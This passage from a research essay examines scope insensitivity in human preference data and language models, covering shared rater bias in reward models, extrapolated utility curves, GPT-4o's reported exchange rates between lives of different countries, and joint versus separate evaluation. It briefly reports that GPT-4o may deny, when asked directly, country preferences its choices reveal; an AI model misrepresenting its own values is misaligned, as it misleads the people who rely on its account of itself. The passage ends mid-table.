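Collecting more answers reduces random error. If raters are evenly split on a question, the measured percentage has a standard error of five percentage points with 100 independent answers and half a point with 10,000. But if an error pushes many raters in the same direction, collecting more answers doesn't remove it from the average.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through an example in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a system with a reward model.) They suggest that raters who spend long periods on distressing material may start to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose a fraction f of the judgements come from raters in this state, which raises their chance of preferring such an answer by δ. The average chance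 then rises by f × δ, however many raters there are.

In one illustration, 20% of the judgements come from affected raters, whose preferences shift by 15 percentage points. An even split becomes 53% to 47%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Random error would hide the shift in 100 answers, but a model trained on 10,000 would learn it accurately.

Training a system on the reward can amplify a small gap. Developers usually penalise the system for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If the penalty has strength λ and training finds the best possible policy, an extra reward gap of Δr multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(Δr/λ). For a gap of 0.12 and λ = 0.1, the odds rise 3.3-fold.

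Raters who work under the same conditions may also make correlated errors. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that the answers carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the average shift.

These results all follow from assumed numbers. Nobody has measured f, δ or the correlation among raters who compare chatbot answers. The evidence that annotators work under psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it doesn't show that strain changes their preferences. The paper proposes a pilot study, but only to check whether its measures of emotional style are reliable. The claim about distressed raters is therefore a plausible hypothesis, though the arithmetic also applies to any other error that raters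 share.

Scope insensitivity would be a much larger shared error. Suppose 35% of raters with linear values misread large numbers, about the same share as in the number-line experiments. These raters therefore prefer saving one million people for certain to a 10% chance of saving ten billion, while the others prefer the gamble. If 1% of each group choose the option they didn't intend, 65% of raters choose the gamble instead of 99%. The gamble's reward advantage falls from 4.6 to 0.6, and recruiting more raters from the same population won't restore it.

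Even random mistakes don't cancel out when nearly everyone agrees. If all raters prefer the larger number, every mistake favours the smaller one, whereas mistakes on an evenly balanced question go in both directions. If 1% of answers are mistakes, the larger number will be chosen about 99% of the time, and more data would measure that figure more precisely but never bring it to 100%.

Testing the reward model on new answers may not reveal errors that raters share, either. Developers often judge a reward model by how well it predicts choices held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that if the same population of raters made those choices, the test contains the same bias. A model that had learned to treat a million and a billion as neighbouring steps would then score well, because the raters do the same.

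### Beyond the numbers raters saw

So far, we have assumed that raters judge every quantity the system needs. If they judge only smaller quantities, the reward for larger ones depends on how the model extends the curve, as it did with the survey answers.

Suppose raters compare numbers of lives between a thousand and a million, and 99% choose a million over a thousand. The table shows three reward functions that fit this result, where n is the number of lives and each function is zero at a thousand. They are a power function, 7.89 × (n^0.05 − 1000^0.05); a logarithm, 1.53 × log10(n/1000); and a bounded function, 22.2 × (1000^−0.05 − n^−0.05), which has a ceiling of 15.7.

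| Lives saved | Power | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 32,000 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| 10^30 | 238 | 41 | 15 |

The three functions make almost the same predictions within the range raters saw. They predict that 89%, 91% and 92% of raters, respectively, would choose 32,000 lives over 1,000. With 100 raters, the standard error is about three percentage points, which is too large to determine from the survey which function was right.

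Suppose the system can either save ten billion people for certain or take a gamble that saves 10^30 if it succeeds and a thousand if it fails. With the power function, it would take the gamble if the chance of success were above 6%. The threshold is 26% with the logarithm and 58% with the bounded function. The raters never considered such a choice, and their answers are compatible with all three functions.

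A neural network might not follow any of these curves. Its output might depend on the number of digits, on words such as "billion", or on a feature of the sentence that has little to do with quantity. Pukdee and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees correct predictions only for the kinds of pairs that appear in the data.

Raters would have to compare large numbers with small ones, not only with each other. If some raters compared thousands with millions and others compared billions with trillions, a developer could add any constant to the rewards for billions and trillions without changing how well they fit the data. The data wouldn't show that a billion lives were better than a million. The model might still get this right, but only because of what it had learned about numbers elsewhere.

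### Evidence from trained models

There appears to be no published experiment that trains a reward model on human judgements spanning many orders of magnitude, although one could exist outside the machine-learning literature. The two routes to a logarithm follow from the Bradley-Terry formula, but nobody seems to have tested how strongly they affect a real system's judgements about very large numbers of lives.

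*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest case. Workers wrote pairs of everyday scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. The researchers fitted the language model RoBERTa-large to these rankings with the same formula as above. The full dataset contained about 23,000 pairs after other workers ranked the scenarios again and the researchers discarded those with substantial disagreement. This filtering made the labels cleaner, but it also removed the disagreement from which a Bradley-Terry model learns how much more pleasant one scenario is than another.

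The model gave "Everyone on Earth died" a higher score than "I got into a severe car accident", which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a scope insensitivity bias. Its scores for winning money also fell as the amount rose, from 15.2 for $100,000 to 14.9 for $101,000 and 11.5 for $101,101.

Neither mistake is good evidence that the model had copied compressed human values. The workers were judging how pleasant an event was for one person, not how bad it was for the world. Compressed values would also still rank $101,000 above $100,000, so the model must have misread the amounts or reacted to the wording. It also scored a half-full cup well above a half-empty one, though the two descriptions differ only in wording. Current models are far more capable and may not make these errors, but the example shows that a learned reward can contain distortions that its raters never had.

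A much larger dataset comes from the Moral Machine, an online game in which people from over 200 countries made about forty million choices in moral dilemmas. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) uses this dataset to build models that predict people's judgements. One of the nine features the game varied was whether more or fewer lives were saved. But the dilemmas involve passengers and pedestrians, so the numbers are small. Even a model that fit every choice perfectly would have to extrapolate to assign a reward to saving ten billion lives.

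Researchers could first experiment on simulated raters with linear values and a 1% slip rate. They could ask these raters about numbers from a thousand to a trillion and train several reward models on differently spaced questions. Because they would know the raters' true values, they could measure how much of the compression came from training. They could then repeat the test with real raters, whose values they wouldn't know.

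## What language models' choices show about large quantities

Language models learn from human text, and developers usually train them further on human judgements. Their choices are therefore indirect evidence of what a system learns about quantity from such data, even if nobody has trained a reward model on answers about billions of lives. Models are also convenient to study because a researcher can ask one model thousands of questions and repeat each as often as needed.

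### Turning choices into utilities

*Utility Engineering*, the largest study of this kind, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Its main experiments used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers tested 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, mostly ones whose outcomes the model seemed to value about equally, judging by its earlier answers. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

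They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model. It treats an outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by one standard deviation of the combined noise, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

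The fitted utilities of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, predicted 92% of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting. According to the conference version of *Utility Engineering*, the same procedure predicted only 50.3% of random answers. More capable models generally had more predictable choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven mostly newer models and four types of outcome, three of which concerned numbers of lives saved. Their fits predicted 94% of held-out choices on average and never less than 89%.

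One ranking therefore seems to describe most of a model's choices. But, as *Utility Engineering* notes, a ranking doesn't determine the spacing between utilities. The spacing has to be inferred from how often the model chooses each option, using the assumption about noise.

When the choice is easy, twenty answers per pair give little information about how far apart a model places the two outcomes. A model that chose the better option 86% of the time would still choose it in all 20 answers about 5% of the time. The researchers avoided some of this problem by concentrating on close pairs, but a capable model will presumably choose 1,000 lives over ten from the same country every time, in which case the distance between those two outcomes must come mainly from comparisons with other things.

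### Logarithmic curves

To compare different goods, the researchers offered quantities of each one, such as lives from different countries or years of wellbeing for different people. They fitted the utility of N units of each good with

U(N) = a × ln N + b,

where a is how strongly the model responds to quantity and b sets the height of the curve. They report that this often fitted very well.

The fit is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers dropped any good whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05. At that threshold, a typical point misses the curve by about 0.22 utility units. Goods that the model valued in some other way could therefore be missing from the results.

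*Utility Engineering* plots only one set of curves, which also covers a small range of quantities. The curves show how GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of 13 individuals, from about 0.1 to 10 quality-adjusted life-years. The paper doesn't list the numbers of lives it used for the country comparisons.

Many curves look logarithmic over a hundredfold range. Suppose a good's utility rises by one unit with every tenfold increase, from −1 at 0.1 years to 1 at 10 years. A power function with an exponent of 0.1 can match both ends and stay within 0.12 of the logarithm in between, well below the typical error the researchers allowed. But at ten billion years the logarithm gives 10 and the power function gives about 39. GPT-4o's curves are therefore good evidence that it responds less than proportionally to small quantities in this task, but weak evidence about which curve it would follow for large ones.

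### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results from *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates. GPT-4o treated roughly ten lives from the United States as equal to one from Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. It valued lives from Nigeria, Pakistan and India most and lives from the United States least. When asked directly, the same model may deny that it values people from some countries more than others.

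These rates depend on how the model responds to numbers as well as on which country it favours. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is the same at every quantity and equals

exp((b1 − b2) / a).

The gap b1 − b2 is a fixed bonus for one country that doesn't grow with the number of lives. If GPT-4o kept its bonus for Japan but responded twice as strongly to numbers, the exchange rate would fall from 10 to about 3.2. If it responded half as strongly, the rate would rise to 100. A modest bias can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate when scope insensitivity is strong.

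The chart of exchange rates for individuals has a scale from 0.00001 to 1,000. But if the choices involved only 0.1 to 10 years for each person, the quantities could differ by at most a factor of 100. Any exchange rate above 100 or below 0.01 would then have to come from extending the fitted curves to quantities that weren't in the choices.

If the slopes differ, there is no single exchange rate. Suppose the utility of N1 units of one good is ln N1 and the utility of N2 units of another is 0.9 × ln N2. The two are equal when N2 = N1^(1/0.9), which gives these results:

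| Units of the first good | Equal number of the second | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6 million | 4.6 |
| 10^10 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 13 |
| 10^30 | 2.2 × 10^33 | 2,150 |

The model looks almost impartial between the two goods at ten units, but with the same values it weights the first good 13 times as heavily at ten billion. A developer who tested for bias with small numbers would probably miss this, because a slope of 0.9 is hard to tell from a slope of 1 over a narrow range. An exchange rate between lives should therefore always be reported with the number of lives at which it applies.

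### Logarithmic values or logarithmic noise

A good logarithmic fit doesn't necessarily show that a model has logarithmic values, because noise can produce the same curve, as it can in a reward model.

Suppose a model values every life equally, but its errors grow in proportion to the numbers. It chooses 200 lives over 100 in 84% of its answers, and two million over one million equally often. The Thurstonian fit therefore has to put the same distance between 100 and 200 as between one million and two million, which produces a perfect logarithmic curve even though the model's value function is linear. If the model instead valued each life in one country half as much as each life in another, the two countries' curves would be parallel, and the fit would still give the correct exchange rate of two.

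Gambles can help distinguish between these explanations. One example is a gamble with a 50% chance of saving a million people and a 50% chance of saving 100. A model with linear values should treat this as equal to saving about 500,000 for certain. A model with logarithmic values should treat it as equal to saving only 10,000, which is halfway between 100 and a million on a logarithmic scale.

*Utility Engineering* did include gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. It compared the fitted utility of each gamble with the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, and its correlation with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.87. This is some evidence that the fitted utilities measure value and not only noise. But the gap is averaged over many kinds of outcome, so a model could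 have a small one without having logarithmic values over lives. The million-or-100 gamble would test this more directly.

The models' tendency to choose "A" regardless of which option it labels adds to the uncertainty. GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. The researchers interpret the repeated "A" as indifference, and they show that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities predict choices much better. Their interpretation seems plausible, but these three questions only place the car's value between $1,000 and $10,000, a tenfold range. If the model's choices about lives are equally imprecise, an exchange rate of ten may be less exact than it looks.

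GPT-4o's utilities stayed strongly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, renamed the options or put the questions after long passages of code, so the results are unlikely to come from one odd prompt. But utilities for many different outcomes can correlate strongly even if the slope for one good changes, so these checks are weaker evidence about the exchange rates.

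The choices are also hard to interpret because the prompts didn't specify what the rest of the world was like. The later version of *Utility Engineering* gives the example of a model that places little value on being told cancer has been cured because it already believes this. Similarly, a model might read "lives saved" in Nigeria and in the United States as describing different emergencies, with different people in need. That could explain part of the difference in exchange rates between the two countries, although it seems less likely to explain the difference between Christians and atheists.

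### Choosing an outcome and working for it

Even if a model's choices reveal its values, those values may not affect what it does on other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by having models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's work was judged best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own preference ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other.

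A panel of three language models then compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each was written for. The table shows how often the judges preferred the work written under the first condition, excluding ties, so 50% means no overall preference.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
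| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect was probably small. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. The second row shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could tell, which rules out the simplest explanation for this result. The last row shows that what the sponsor funded could also matter, at least when it was harmful and developers had probably trained the models to avoid it.

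Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other situations. This is a good reason not to describe GPT-4o as working to save Japanese lives at the expense of American ones. Their conclusion is less reassuring when people ask a model to make decisions. If a government asks a model which of two health programmes to fund, the model needs no motivation beyond answering the question, and its answer is the kind of choice that *Utility Engineering* measured. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues that fits this distinction. It found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

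### Advice about clean water

Stated-preference surveys can also test how a model responds to quantity, without requiring a utility curve. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a water-quality survey that Vossler and colleagues had already conducted with households in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. Each model advised a four-person household on whether to vote for a policy that would raise its taxes for five years. The policies improved water quality in the household's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, or the full study region, which contained the home and was about 25 times as large as either watershed.

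The researchers tried ten yearly taxes from $20 to $3,000 and three household incomes, and asked each question ten times. They defined the household's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half the answers were "yes". They argue that a failed scope test is a mistake and not a preference, because the model was advising someone else. If one policy does everything another does and more, it is bad advice to tell the household to pay less for the policy that does more.

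The two weakest models barely responded to the price. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its answers for the individual watersheds at an income of $75,000, including when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini did so 87% of the time at that tax. A scope test can't show whether such a model values larger quantities more, because the model would accept the highest tax for everything. A habit of saying yes may be part of the problem, and Alexander and Kling plan to investigate this by reversing the order of the options.

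Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave more informative answers but priced the full region below the watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons. Only one of these five failures remained statistically significant when the researchers fitted a curve to all the votes. In that case, Sonnet 4.5 advised a household earning $35,000 to pay up to $1,620 for its own watershed and $919 for the whole region. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison the researchers could score.

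But a model that pays the same amount for both areas also passes this test, so the next table shows how much the payments changed. It uses the fitted curves for an income of $75,000, about the average in the human sample. "One level" means improving every area by one step on a six-step scale, and "minimum level 3" means bringing the worst areas up to that standard. The elasticities assume that the region is exactly 25 times as large.

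| Respondent | One level: local, region | Elasticity | Minimum level 3: local, region | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $316, $300 | −0.02 | $217, $207 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155, $1,463 | 0.07 | $1,220, $1,058 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623, $2,066 | 0.07 | $1,184, $1,747 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | $3,156, $2,524 | −0.07 | $2,945, $2,657 | −0.03 |

(GPT-4o's $3,156 lies above the highest tax on offer, so it is an extrapolation.)

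People didn't pay more for the larger region. The small decreases in their payments are within the margin of error, as is Sonnet 5's decrease for minimum level 3. Only Terra's payments rose for both improvements, and the higher of its two elasticities is 0.12, the same as for the Norwegian oil spills before the correction for beliefs. The newest models are more consistent than the older ones, but their payments hardly change when the area increases 25-fold.

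This may be partly justified, because a household can reasonably care less about water it will never see or use. The people and models in the table that priced a distant watershed all valued it less than a local one. People valued the one-level improvement in the distant watershed at $165, while Sonnet 5 valued it at $462 and Terra at $925.

However, distance can't easily explain the whole pattern. Sonnet 5's figures are $1,155 for cleaning up the local watershed and $462 for a distant one, so cleaning up both should be worth about $1,617. Yet its figure for a region the size of 25 watersheds is only $1,463. Terra's figures are $2,548 for the two watersheds and $2,066 for the region, and people's are $481 and $300. This comparison is a rough version of the adding-up test. A household with these values might still pass that test if it cared much less about distant water once its own was clean.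 But its concern would have to fall sharply, because cleaning up the other 24 watersheds would then have to be worth less in total than cleaning up one of them on its own.

The models also differed from people in ways unrelated to area. On average, Sonnet 5 would pay about four times as much as people, and Terra about six times. When household income rose from $35,000 to $75,000, the models' payments rose at least in proportion, whereas people's payments usually rise much less than their income. A model that closely matched one human distortion could therefore still be a poor guide to the others.

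The response format mattered as well. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models to name the highest tax worth paying. Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, though it had never voted against a tax of $3,000, even for a household with less money. Its answers were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure. Asking Haiku to vote and asking it to name a figure would therefore give a researcher very different estimates of what it thought clean water was worth.

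A model could pass the tests without weighing the quantities. Alexander and Kling point out that a simple rule would pass, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant water. The models' training data may also have included work on scope tests, since economists have published on them for decades. The researchers withheld the name of the water-quality scale to make the original survey harder to recognise, but this can't remove what a model has learned about such surveys.

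### Separating the raters from the text

All of these models show some compressed responses to quantity, as people do. They could have learned this from human raters or from their original training text, which includes news reports about disasters, economics textbooks and a great deal of writing in which people treat millions and billions alike. The compression could also come from the way researchers fit curves to the models' choices.

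*Utility Engineering* found that models from different developers had more similar utilities as they became more capable, and hypothesizes that this is because their training texts overlap. The similarity could also come from developers using similar raters, similar instructions or answers from one another's models.

A more direct approach is to compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the same model after developers have post-trained it to be an assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using records of psychological experiments with about 208,000 participants. Base models predicted the participants' responses better than post-trained models did in almost every comparison.

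The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human heuristics and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites some of them. If scope insensitivity follows this pattern, post-training might weaken it. But their results average over hundreds of experiments and don't isolate responses to large numbers. Post-training also combines human ratings with written examples, automatic checks of answers and other methods, so a change after post-training doesn't show what the raters contributed.

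*Utility Engineering* includes an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of other people's choices. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reproduce the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. On questions it hadn't seen in training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Training a model on choices can therefore also change its choices on new questions.

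But a larger language model played the citizens, six for each question, using profiles based on US census data. Binz and colleagues found that giving models this sort of personal information barely improved their predictions of individual people. Six votes per question also measure strength of preference poorly.

The same design could work with human raters. Researchers could record how one base model chooses between numbers of lives and between gambles over them, train copies of it on judgements from different groups of raters, and then test the copies on the same choices. If the training differed only in the raters, and the copies trained by raters with more compressed values also became more compressed, the difference would have come from the raters.

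## Rating outcomes alone or side by side

A researcher can change the question instead of training on whatever answers raters give. Each person in the bird survey saw a single number, and a rater who scores "ten billion lives saved" on its own has just as little to compare it with. Showing several quantities together is easy and often makes people respond much more strongly to quantity, but it is harder to tell whether their new answers are closer to what they value.

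### Numbers without a reference

The psychologist Christopher Hsee explains this difference with the evaluability hypothesis. People may understand a number and know that more is better without knowing how good that number is. In Hsee's *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), 112 students said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and averaged 4.9.

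*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the salaries students offered to two job candidates. Students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 to the one with better grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Students who saw both offered $31,200 to the one with better grades and $33,200 to the one with more experience. They knew what a good grade was, but the experienced candidate's 70 programs meant little to them until they could compare that number with the other candidate's 10.

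A reference can also help someone who sees only one option. In another experiment by Hsee and colleagues, 294 students rated a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one exam score, and some also learned the average score or the worst and best scores.

| What students knew about the exam | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
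| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Hsee and colleagues think the bird survey resembles the first row, because respondents didn't know whether 2,000 dead birds was a lot. Ratings of lives saved may be closer to the second row. People know that saving nobody is the neutral point, so saving a million lives and saving ten billion both count as "good" and may get similar scores.

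Telling raters the best possible outcome would help, as in the third row, but lives saved have no natural maximum. The researcher would have to choose one, and the wider the stated range, the less a given difference in lives saved affects the ratings. A million lives would look impressive if the maximum were two million and negligible if it were ten billion.

### Comparing numbers of people

People generally respond more to numbers when they can compare them. Hsee and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Frederick and Fischhoff, who found that people were much more sensitive to size when each respondent valued several goods of different sizes than when separate groups valued one each. They also cite Baron, who found that people's tendency to judge by proportions was weaker when they evaluated options side by side. This fits the disease experiment described earlier, in which many students stopped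 favouring smaller diseases once they could rank the treatments by lives saved.

Joint evaluation can reverse the preference for helping one person over many. Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021), in *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving*, report that studies consistently find more concern for an individual than for a group. In their three experiments, with 1,348 participants, people showed more concern for the group when they responded to appeals side by side.

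But comparing outcomes side by side doesn't guarantee that responses will be proportional to quantity. Caviola and colleagues' participants saw both civilisations at once and still preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. The language models in *Utility Engineering* also compared outcomes in pairs, and their fitted utilities were still roughly logarithmic in quantity.

In practice, most raters would fall somewhere between judging outcomes alone and judging them side by side. Hsee and colleagues point out that someone who judges options one after another may remember earlier ones and compare them. A rater who works through hundreds of outcomes might therefore give ten billion lives one score in the morning and a different one in the afternoon. Showing everyone the same range of examples beforehand would reduce this drift, but the examples would influence every answer.

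### Asking about one person first

*Unit Asking* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) uses comparison as a fundraising method: donors first say what they would hypothetically give to help one person, then decide what to give to the whole group. The Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause* describes the first experiment, in which 180 people considered Christmas gifts for 20 poor schoolchildren. Those asked only about all 20 would give about $18 on average, compared with about $49 for those first asked about one child.

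Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, puts the original average at about $15 when people were asked only about one child, though he had to estimate some of the figures. An increase from $15 for one child to $18 for 20 children gives a scope elasticity of 0.06. If the people who gave $49 for 20 children would also have given $15 for one child, their elasticity was about 0.40.

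Replications have also found the effect, but it was smaller. Simmons found effects of 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 in the original, and only the 0.48 effect was statistically significant. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Unit Asking*, tested 1,039 Americans with appeals for 20 children, 20 koalas or 20 forest fires. The average donation was $15.03 with unit asking and $8.25 without it. However, 34% of those first asked about one child offered the same amount for all 20. The figure was 40% for koalas and 53% for fires.

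Donors may give more without responding to the size of the group. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) tested this in four studies with 2,045 participants and found no evidence that larger groups received more. The method seemed to give donations a one-off boost, regardless of group size. That helps a charity, but a reward model trained on such answers would learn that many people matter more than one and almost nothing about the difference between a million and ten billion. A fifth study, with 537 participants, asked for a valuation instead of a donation and found that people responded to quantity with every questioning method. The kind of judgement people are asked to make may therefore matter more than the preliminary question.

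The preliminary question can also backfire. In *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* (Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2023), 3,442 participants acted as policymakers for an aid organisation. In the first study, participants rated a project to treat one child and three adults for a parasitic disease. Those who had already rated a smaller project in another village were less motivated to support the larger one than those who had not.

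A second study increased the larger group to as many as 20 people and found the same reversal. Unit asking worked only in the third study, when the first person belonged to the group that participants considered next. This suggests that raters should see the smaller quantity as part of the larger one. For the ten-billion question, a researcher could first ask about a million people and then say that they are among the ten billion.

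### Language models rating money

Language models show a similar difference between separate and joint evaluation. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They fitted power functions like the n^a used earlier for lives, where an exponent of 1 means the ratings were proportional to the money. When each amount appeared in a separate prompt, the exponents for nine models ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The models often gave even small amounts nearly the strongest possible ratings.

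Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts with their earlier ratings visible, and then with all the amounts in a single prompt. Marks and Vollberg repeated the experiment with percentage changes in a stock's price. The last column of the table shows how much the rating would rise if the amount increased 60-fold, from £0.20 to £12, and the exponent were in the gambling range.

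| How the two models rated amounts | Exponent, gambling | Exponent, stocks | Rise in rating, gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 | about 2-fold |
| One at a time, earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 | 4- to 10-fold |
| All in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 35- to 55-fold |

If the gambling exponents applied to lives at every scale, the same two models would require a chance of at least 16% to take the ten-billion gamble when they rated outcomes alone, but no more than 0.033% when they rated them together. This is a long extrapolation from an experiment that used small sums of money and reports of feeling, with no lives at stake, and the comparison covered only two models.

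The single prompt also changed the response format by requiring the model to return all its ratings in one list. Marks and Vollberg therefore rely on the middle row, where the model still answered one question at a time. The prompts in that row were longer, but it isn't obvious why length alone would make the ratings more proportional. Individual runs also varied a lot around the average, with some nearly linear and others close to a step function.

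The models' flat ratings seem to have predicted their choices poorly. Five of the nine models took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, even though their separate ratings of large and small amounts were almost the same. But a choice always puts amounts side by side, so this doesn't show that the models had linear values all along. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models construct a valuation when asked instead of retrieving a stored one.

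### Value or arithmetic

Joint evaluation might help raters express an existing concern for numbers. It might also prompt them to do arithmetic, because a list in which only the number changes makes it obvious what they are supposed to respond to. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* cites evidence that people take longer over joint evaluations and rely more on quantities and less on feeling. That description fits both explanations.

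In Marks and Vollberg's study, the joint ratings fell on a few shared straight lines. A model that multiplied each amount by four would produce one of these lines, rating £12 at 48, but so would a model that valued money linearly.

People also respond to differences unrelated to the number of lives. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, 287 people considered donating to charities that differed only in how far they were from their fundraising goals. When people saw both charities, they gave an average of 65 to the one farther from its goal and 35 to the other. When they saw only one, the averages were 56 and 51, which were not significantly different. Donors may care about the gap, or they may have used it because it was the only difference they could see.

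Researchers can make the number less conspicuous by varying other features too. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* varied both the cost-effectiveness of charities and the share of money they spent on overheads. In joint evaluation, people responded to both, giving more to the more effective charities and penalising high overheads when effectiveness was equal.

The age of the people helped can matter more than their number. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) compared separate evaluation, joint evaluation and forced choice in ten studies with 9,187 participants. Moche and colleagues report that, in forced choices, significantly more people supported a project that helped fewer children (such as four) than one that helped more adults (such as six).

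A similar experiment could use programmes that differ in lives saved, age, cause of death and country. If the scope elasticity stays high, raters probably care about the number itself. If it falls sharply, the simpler list may have prompted arithmetic, or the extra details may have distracted raters from a number they care about. A useful control would be a list in which only an irrelevant number changes, such as the page count of each programme's planning document. If ratings rise with the page count, the format produces at least part of the response.

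Researchers could also have raters judge new quantities in a different kind of disaster, one at a time, a week after seeing the list. If their answers still rise steeply, they have probably learned something about the numbers that they can apply without the list, as people may do after practising on nested number lines. If the answers flatten again, the steeper response depended on the list. This test wouldn't work for a language model in a fresh prompt, because it has no memory of the list. Researchers would have to train the model on joint ratings and then test it on single outcomes.

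Separate judgements are not necessarily more authentic, since they can favour options that are plainly worse. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged dinnerware sets separately valued a set of 24 intact pieces above one with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

However, Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, questions whether either mode is reliable. According to a post of the same name on the blog Conversable Economist (2018), he rejects the idea that the added context necessarily makes joint evaluation more meaningful. Hsee and colleagues give an example of how joint evaluation can mislead. A shopper comparing loudspeakers in a shop may choose an ugly pair because it sounds slightly better than another. At home, without the other pair for comparison, the shopper can't hear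 the difference but still notices the ugliness.

That argument has little force when the outcomes are lives. The shopper will use only one pair of speakers, but a person saved from death benefits just as much whether or not a rater compared their programme with a larger one. The more relevant worry is that raters will give too much weight to whatever difference they can see in the list.

### Ten billion on a response scale

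Marks and Vollberg's amounts covered only a 60-fold range, so the models could rate them proportionally on a 50-point scale. Half of the 20 amounts were £2 or less, so spreading the ratings evenly down the list would have given £2 about 25 points, compared with about 8 for a proportional rating. The nearly linear results therefore show that the models used the amounts and not just their order.

A list of outcomes that save between 10 and ten billion lives covers a billion-fold range. As with the 1-to-7 ratings, a rater who valued every life equally and used a linear scale would have to give most of the outcomes the same score as saving nobody.

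A logarithmic scale has room for a different score on every line. Its marks could read 1, 10, 100 and so on, each meaning ten times as valuable as the one before. But the scale also suggests an answer to raters. The table shows what happens if unsure raters move up one mark per line on a ten-line list, where each line has ten times as many lives as the one before.

| Lives saved | Score on a linear scale, in steps of 10 | Score on a logarithmic scale, one mark at a time |
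|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
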